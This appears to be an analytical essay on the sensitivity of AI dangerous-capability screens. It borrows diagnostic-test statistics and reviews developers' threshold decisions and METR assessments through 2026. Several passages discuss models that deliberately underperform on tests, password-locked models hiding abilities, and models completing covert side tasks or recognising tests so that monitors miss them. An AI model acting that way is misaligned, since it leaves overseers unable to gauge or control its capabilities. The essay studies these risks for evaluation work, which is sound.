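Checking negative results less rigorously than positive ones creates a related problem. In a study of a test for broken elbows, patients with a positive result had an X-ray, while most with a negative result only got a phone call about a week later. De Groot and colleagues corrected the figures using the 181 patients with a negative result who did have an X-ray, and the share of negative results that were right fell below the 97% the test was supposed to reach. A developer would make the same mistake by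 releasing a model after a negative screen and treating a few months without incidents as proof that the screen was right.

### Rerunning old screens on newer models

Evaluators can get some confirmed positives from models that have since shown a dangerous capability. They could run a 2025 screen on GPT-6 Astra, keeping the screen's original prompts, token budget and pass mark, and see whether the result is positive. If the screen misses a model that can break into a hardened network, it isn't fit to rule out that ability in any model.

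Catching Astra would prove much less, because strong models are easier to detect, just as severe meningitis is. The result would not carry over to models just above the threshold. It would be better to test the screen on models that only sometimes succeed at the full task, as Claude Mythos Preview did on The Last Ones. Newer models may also have seen the old tests in their training data, which would make the screen look more sensitive than it is.

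Verification bias also affects estimates of an AI screen's sensitivity. A model is listed as capable only if some test detected its capability. If a model deliberately underperformed on every test, nobody would list it, and the screen's failure to detect it would never count as a miss.

Turtayev and colleagues' results for GPT-4o are a back-test of this kind on a single model. GPT-4o scored high in their best set-up, which shows that it could do most of the InterCode-CTF tasks, so most of its failures in their weakest set-up were misses. Whole screens could be back-tested in the same way whenever a model turns out to be more capable than its first evaluation suggested, as long as someone has kept the original software and settings.

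### Models built to have the ability

Researchers can also create their own positives by training a model to have an ability and then to conceal it. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) used models that perform well at a task if the prompt contains a password and otherwise imitate a weaker model. An evaluator without the password then tries to bring out an ability that the researchers know is there.

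Taylor and colleagues' experiment with deliberate underperformance worked in a similar way, but it provides little evidence about sensitivity. It detected one of two models, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 1% to 99%. Researchers could build far more such models, but if these all start from the same few base models, the problem of related cases arises again.

The larger doubt is whether an artificial case resembles a natural one. The password study lists several possible differences:

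- Its models were trained specifically to do the task well, so the hidden ability may lie closer to the surface than it would in an ordinary model.
- A real model might rarely stumble on its hidden ability by itself, in which case training that rewards success would have less to work with.
- The method covers only abilities that the right prompt could bring out, not those that need better tools or more training.
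- The result depends on how thoroughly the researchers locked the model, as well as on how good the evaluator is.

The first two differences would make a screen look more sensitive than it is. A screen that often fails on built models is therefore probably too insensitive to rely on. A good score mainly shows that the screen can detect this kind of concealment. For the most dangerous abilities, researchers would also have to use a harmless substitute, since building dozens of models that can design a pathogen would create the danger the screen is meant to detect.

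### Estimating sensitivity without a reference standard

Medical statisticians can estimate the accuracy of tests without any confirmed cases. In latent-class analysis, they treat each patient's true state as unknown and infer both that state and the tests' accuracy from the pattern of results. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, worked out the simplest practical version, which uses two tests and two groups of people with different rates of the disease.

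The six unknowns are the sensitivity and specificity of each test and the base rate in each group. Two tests can give four combinations of results, whose shares add up to 100%, so each group supplies three independent numbers. Two groups supply six, just enough to solve for the unknowns. This works only if each test has the same sensitivity and specificity in both groups, and if the two tests make their errors independently among ill people and among healthy people.

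Hui and Walter applied this method to two skin tests for tuberculosis, using data on 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. They estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. Among 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by laboratory culture, the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3%. The estimates are impressively close to these figures, but the check is not wholly independent because the confirmed patients came from the same research at the sanatorium.

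For AI, the groups could be small open models and leading closed ones, and the tests could be a quiz and a practical exercise. But capable models in the leading group would probably be further above the threshold, so the tests would be more sensitive there. There are also far fewer models than there were patients. The two-test version uses all six numbers to find the six unknowns, leaving none to check whether the errors are independent.

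If the tests share a blind spot, the method can go badly wrong without any warning. In the nine-probe example, one capable model in five is invisible to every probe. These models fail everything, exactly like models below the threshold, so a latent-class analysis would count them as below the threshold. It would then put each probe's sensitivity at 37.5% instead of 30%, and the screen's at:

1 − 0.625⁹ ≈ 0.985, or 98.5%

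The true figure is 79%, so the share of missed models is more than 14 times what the analysis reports. The analysis would still fit the data perfectly, and testing more models would not reveal the error. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) concludes that, without independence, such estimates "clearly have no basis".

Statisticians can model the errors that tests share. In *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) simulated five tests, four of which tended to miss the same patients. When the analysis wrongly assumed independence, its 95% intervals contained the true sensitivity of those four tests only about 80% of the time, and the true specificity of the fifth test only 8% of the time. Allowing for shared misses largely fixed this, and Keddie and colleagues recommend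 doing so even when researchers only suspect them. But their corrected analysis assumed the right form of dependence, in which how hard patients are to detect varies by degrees. It would not find a group of patients that every test always misses.

AI researchers use latent-class methods to study models that act as judges. For example, *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) asks a model to judge repeatedly whether an answer is correct, and estimates how often its verdicts are wrong. The cases in that analysis are the answers, which are plentiful, but estimating a screen's sensitivity would require using the AI models themselves as cases.

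*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) drops the independence assumption and gives a range instead of a single estimate. It uses cases with known answers to set limits on sensitivity and specificity, then calculates how common a trait could be among the remaining cases. An AI evaluator could bound a base rate the same way, but would first need a lower limit on the screen's sensitivity, which can only come from testing models known to be capable.

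## What have developers concluded from negative results?

AI companies have to decide how to treat each new model without knowing how sensitive their tests are. Their safety policies set out which tests to run first, when to run more expensive ones, and what counts as enough evidence that a model is below a capability threshold. This section mainly covers Anthropic's decisions, because its public record runs from its first policy in 2023 to a judgement in November 2026 that its newest model had not crossed the higher of two biology thresholds.

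### Cheap tests first

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company began with a preliminary assessment, which asked only whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to get a full assessment. A model met this standard in either of two ways:

- On automated tests in risky fields, it improved by as much as a fourfold increase in effective compute would predict. Effective compute counts both computing power and better algorithms.
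- Six months' worth of better prompting, tools and extra training had accumulated since the last full assessment.

If neither applied, Anthropic did no further testing, because at this stage similarity to a model that had already passed was enough to rule out a dangerous capability. Anthropic always compared a new model with the last fully assessed one, so a series of small upgrades could not add up to a large untested change. But if Anthropic had wrongly ruled out a capability in the earlier model, it also wrongly cleared every model that relied on that result.

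For a full assessment, Anthropic had to identify the most likely ways a model could contribute to severe harm and show strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. It also had to check that failures came from the model and not from the test. Evaluators had to test a version without safety training, give it the resources a realistic attacker would have, and informally forecast how much the results would improve before the next round.

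If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed that threshold. This default suits insensitive tests because an inconclusive result leads to stronger safeguards.

For AI research, Anthropic relied on one prerequisite test. It considered both of its thresholds ruled out as long as a model could not complete a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours.

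The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also starts with automated tests. Each test has an "indicator" score, fixed in advance, at which a model may have crossed a threshold. A low score is evidence that the model has not crossed it, but an internal safety group makes the decision. After reviewing the results, the group can decide that the model has crossed the threshold, that it has not, or that OpenAI needs a "deep dive", such as expert testing or a laboratory study.

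Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets alert thresholds below its critical capability levels to give the company time to prepare. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for one type of help with cyberattacks. Google concluded that the model had not reached the critical level, but that a version released within months might. It therefore sped up its work on safeguards.

### Anthropic's yellow line

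Anthropic staff have used the term "yellow line" for a similar warning level. It is the score above which the company can no longer rule out a dangerous capability, and it should be lower than the score at which the capability is definitely present. For Claude 3 Opus in 2024, the yellow line for autonomy was solving at least half of five tasks that would each take an expert two to eight hours. A task counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts.

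Allowing ten attempts per task made this test far more sensitive. With ten attempts, a model that succeeds on 10% of independent attempts at each task would solve any given task 65% of the time and reach the yellow line (at least three of the five tasks) 77% of the time. With one attempt per task, it would reach the yellow line less than 1% of the time.

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason in writing or taking the best of several answers. It thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models was low. The original policy also included a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute, but the tests in one field had not been designed to establish that margin. Anthropic had relied on rough predictions because its methods could not give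 confident ones. It dropped the fixed margin from the new policy.

### When Anthropic could not rule out a threshold

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a stronger set of safeguards, called ASL-3, that included filters against dangerous answers and better protection against theft of the model. The threshold for these safeguards was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had clearly ruled out this ability for every earlier model. It said it could no longer do so for Opus 4, though it had not determined that the model was over the threshold.

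After this decision, Anthropic still had to rule out that the model had reached a higher threshold. The policy required the company to confirm that the model did not need the next set of safeguards, which for weapons meant showing that the model could not substantially help state programmes.

The question about the lower threshold was never settled. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model crosses the current version of that threshold, which is called CB-1 and covers only chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic treats its leading models as if they do. Because the safeguards are already in place, it has less reason to find out, and its policy allows it to spend less time on the question.

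OpenAI reasoned the same way in August 2026, when it tightened its security because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level.

### From thresholds to overall risk

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, but added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Ruling it out required judgements "more subjective than we would like", and the main evidence by then was a survey of employees. Anthropic therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Crossing the threshold would have required a similar analysis, so the report gave some protection if the rule-out was wrong.

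Two weeks later, Anthropic published *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite. Anthropic said it could not give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations would decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. The first policy, in 2023, had specified tests in advance, and since 2024 Anthropic had instead required a case that each model was far enough below the thresholds. Version 3.0 keeps the thresholds as one part of a larger argument and says Anthropic will publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering capabilities, safeguards and the remaining risk together.

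Their definitions have also changed repeatedly. The most recent ones in the table come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Version | Higher biology threshold | AI research threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 (May 2025) | Substantially helps moderately resourced state programmes | Lower: automates the work of an entry-level researcher. Higher: dramatically accelerates AI progress |
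| 3.0 (February 2026) | Significantly helps groups such as moderately resourced teams with experts to make weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | Could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Replaces the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19 | Replaces all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or doubles the rate of AI progress |

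A negative result under one definition can't be assumed to hold under the next. In version 3.0, Anthropic replaced the entry-level research threshold, which it had just described as hard to rule out, with a much higher one that is therefore easier to rule out. Anthropic acknowledges that adding earlier thresholds that are easier to measure may be sensible.

Version 3.4 also no longer contains the general default that a model counts as over a threshold unless Anthropic can show otherwise. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic must now make a strong argument but also decides what counts as one. He argues that a company that badly wants to release a model can always convince itself that its argument is strong enough. He would prefer firm commitments that bind Anthropic even when keeping them is expensive. He also reports a defence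 by Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky, who says a report is more likely to be honest and complete if it can't block a release.

Both points seem right to me as descriptions of incentives. Candour helps outsiders judge a company's decision to rule out a dangerous capability, but only a default or an outside veto protects them if the company judges badly.

### Ruling out automated AI research

METR has assessed the AI research abilities of Anthropic's last three Mythos models before release. In June 2026, it ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping for a quick upper bound on the model's abilities (METR, 2026). It could not establish one because it had too few sufficiently hard tasks. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. It had seen the model misread subtle instructions and choose poor measures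 of success, and the overall results fitted the existing trend.

By September, METR was using its own tests only to supplement other evidence. For Mythos 5.1, it relied mainly on past trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Because all the scores came from one developer, the same weakness in elicitation could affect all of them.

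METR was uncertain about Mythos 5.2, released in November, but again thought full automation unlikely. It also considered the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers. These observations were of an early version and dated from September 23, almost seven weeks before the release. METR drafted the summary of its findings, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR signed off.

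The current threshold has two parts: whether a model can replace researchers, and how fast research is progressing. For the second part, the definition matters as much as the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that, a few days before the release, METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. He disputes Anthropic's decision that the threshold did not apply.

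Anthropic had clarified in July that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools make progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but the overall pace is constant or slowing. The pace has to be double both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much to the research, because the threshold is meant to capture the start of runaway acceleration. METR's estimate presumably compares the pace of research with what it would be without AI, so even a factor of 3 would not establish whether the threshold had been crossed. This negative result will not reassure readers who worry about heavy dependence on AI researchers, whatever the overall pace.

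### The higher biology threshold

A model crosses the higher biology threshold, CB-2, if it could replace one of the few world-leading specialists that a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

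Three months later, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty". Anthropic used several exercises with people as well as automated tests such as the RNA design task. Experts in biological and chemical defence worked with the model on catastrophic scenarios and rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 meant rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2, which meant the model saved an expert a meaningful amount of time. No expert has yet given any Anthropic model a 4. The ratings depend heavily on the rater. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0.

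By contrast, in another exercise, five teams, each pairing a biologist with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. The biologists were plant disease specialists in two teams and general microbiologists in the other three. The teams with plant disease specialists scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the plant disease teams on every measure. Anthropic agreed with the organisers that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise.

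This is close to the kind of substitution that defines CB-2. The exercise does not show that Mythos 5.1 is over the threshold, because it had only five teams, its specialists were not described as world leaders, and planning a defence differs from developing a weapon. But it is some evidence that the model is over the threshold, and the other evidence had to outweigh it.

Anthropic based the rule-out mostly on observed weaknesses. The model had few original ideas, judged strategy poorly, and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination*, notes that the decision depended heavily on labour-intensive evaluations by people. Such evaluations can reveal weaknesses that a quiz would miss, but they are hard to repeat exactly for the next model.

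Anthropic reached its latest judgement in November 2026, when it decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. Teams again had 16 hours, this time for one scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another about rare earths. In the system card passages that Mowshowitz quotes:

- 13 of 16 participants in the first scenario and 14 of 16 in the second said they could not have finished in time without the model.
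- Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5.
- No report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- The model cited research of only shallow relevance and overestimated how new its minor variations on existing work were.

Anthropic concluded that the model was very good at supporting literature reviews and computational analysis, but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

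The feasibility scores are weaker evidence for a rule-out than they look. A team of bacteriophage experts wrote the highest-rated report, yet no report scored above 3. If experts with the model's help also score low, a low score isn't evidence that the model falls short of an expert, since 16 hours may simply be too short. Teams also reported serious practical problems, some caused by the software around the model rather than by its ability, so better tools might have led to better reports. The observed errors of judgement are stronger evidence, because a team that relied on the model in place of a specialist would have nobody to catch them.

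Mowshowitz agrees with the decision. He considers the results a modest improvement and thinks it unlikely that this one step took the model over the threshold. But he wants to know what score would have counted as crossing it. He expects that some later model will bring a sudden advance or that someone will find a way around the current weaknesses, and he is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

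He agrees mainly because the base rate is low, but he doubts the tests' sensitivity. These positions are compatible as long as progress is gradual. After a jump like the one from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the low base rate would no longer apply, and ruling out dangerous capabilities would depend on tests he does not trust to detect the change.

### Arguments from inability

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Safety cases often include an argument from inability, which holds that a model could not cause a particular harm even if it, or someone using it, tried. Developers can support this argument only if they have ruled out the capability to cause that harm.

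Anthropic expects to rely less over time on arguments that its models lack dangerous capabilities. In version 3.4 of its policy, it accepts that an argument for ruling out catastrophic sabotage by AI may at first be simple and "rely heavily on capability limitations". As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the argument should also draw on monitoring, restrictions on what models can do inside the company, and evidence that the models are not inclined to deceive.

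Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines these elements. It first claims that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to act without their monitors noticing. It then considers whether the models have harmful goals and whether safeguards would limit the damage if they did. Anthropic acknowledges that it could be wrong because the models might be better at acting covertly than it believes, their abilities might change suddenly with scale, or they might recognise tests more often than it thinks. These possibilities correspond closely to low sensitivity, an outdated base rate and a common-cause miss, respectively.

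METR reviewed this part of the Risk Report in October 2026. Its best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models had indeed been low as of July, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

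If METR is right, a case that seems to have several independent supports depends mostly on one, which weakens as models improve. The September system card already ranked Mythos 5.1 among the best models Anthropic had tested at completing secret side tasks undetected. Anthropic did not think this raised the risk above the level it had assessed in August.

The Singapore Consensus holds that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. Anthropic's recent judgements do not flatly contradict this view, because the company says only what it thinks is likely and has attached growing reservations. The practical disagreement is over whether concluding that a model probably lacks a capability is enough to act on.

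### The developers' case

Developers reasonably avoid depending on a single test. Anthropic combines automated tasks, expert ratings, team exercises and outside evaluations, which can fail for different reasons. For example, a quiz may have a faulty answer key, and an expert who works with the model for days may use it badly, but neither error affects the other result. Poor results on all these evaluations are therefore stronger evidence that the model lacks a capability than any one score.

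Safety margins also reduce the harm from wrongly ruling out a capability. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 expanded biology safeguards even though it judged both to be below CB-2. Crossing CB-2 would mainly require protecting a wider range of uses at the existing standard, and making policy recommendations on detecting the most worrying threats early. If much of that protection is already in place, a mistake leaves less of it missing, so developers can accept a higher remaining probability that the model has crossed the threshold. This applies less to the version with fewer safeguards. In its announcement of version 5.2 (2026), Anthropic offers Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

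The proposal in *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* would make this practice more explicit by keeping the two biology thresholds as red lines and adding warning levels between them. Each level would be based on which obstacles to making a weapon the model removes. Developers would then have a stated reason to strengthen safeguards before a model crosses the higher threshold.

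Anthropic also tests several versions of a model during training and looks at the trend as well as the final result, so a gradually growing ability should show up before it becomes dangerous. But if the same poor tools limit every version's performance, the trend will still look reassuringly smooth.

### Which premises did Anthropic state?

Anthropic explains two decisions in the summary of findings of the Mythos 5.1 system card. The table shows which premises for ruling out a dangerous capability appear in that summary.

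| Premise | Biology: the model cannot replace rare weapons experts | AI research: the model cannot replace staff or double the pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | No probability, but "modest capability gains" over Mythos 5 and Opus 5 | No probability, but acceleration "in line with current trends" |
| Sensitivity | Not stated | Not stated |
| Independence of misses | Not stated | Not stated |
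| Period of validity | No end date | No end date |

Anthropic reports that, in its biology tests, the model version without safety training, which most of the human testers used, occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of tasks. This could make several tests miss the same ability. Anthropic believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions, but the summary contains no estimate of how often the tests would fail together.

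For AI research, the developer names two conditions, either of which would be enough to cross the threshold, and argues that neither holds. It sees no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI, and it considers the model far from able to replace its researchers, especially senior ones. The pace of progress is a partial check on whether the model could replace researchers, since a model that could replace the whole research staff should eventually change that pace. But the effect would take time to appear, and a newly released model has had little time to produce it.

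Anthropic's policy determines how long a negative result remains valid. It requires the company to publish a new Risk Report every three to six months and a separate analysis whenever it releases a significantly more capable model. Version 2.2 of the policy also required a full reassessment once six months' worth of better elicitation had accumulated, even if the model itself had not changed. Version 3.4 does not include this requirement, although outsiders can keep finding better ways to use a model after its release.

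The comparison with earlier models is the closest thing to a base rate in either decision, but for biology it is weak evidence. Mythos 5 was already a much less clear case than its predecessors. Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as a modest gain over Mythos 5, and Mowshowitz described Mythos 5.2 as another modest improvement. Each gain may well be too small to cross the threshold by itself, but several small gains from an unclear starting point can together cross it.
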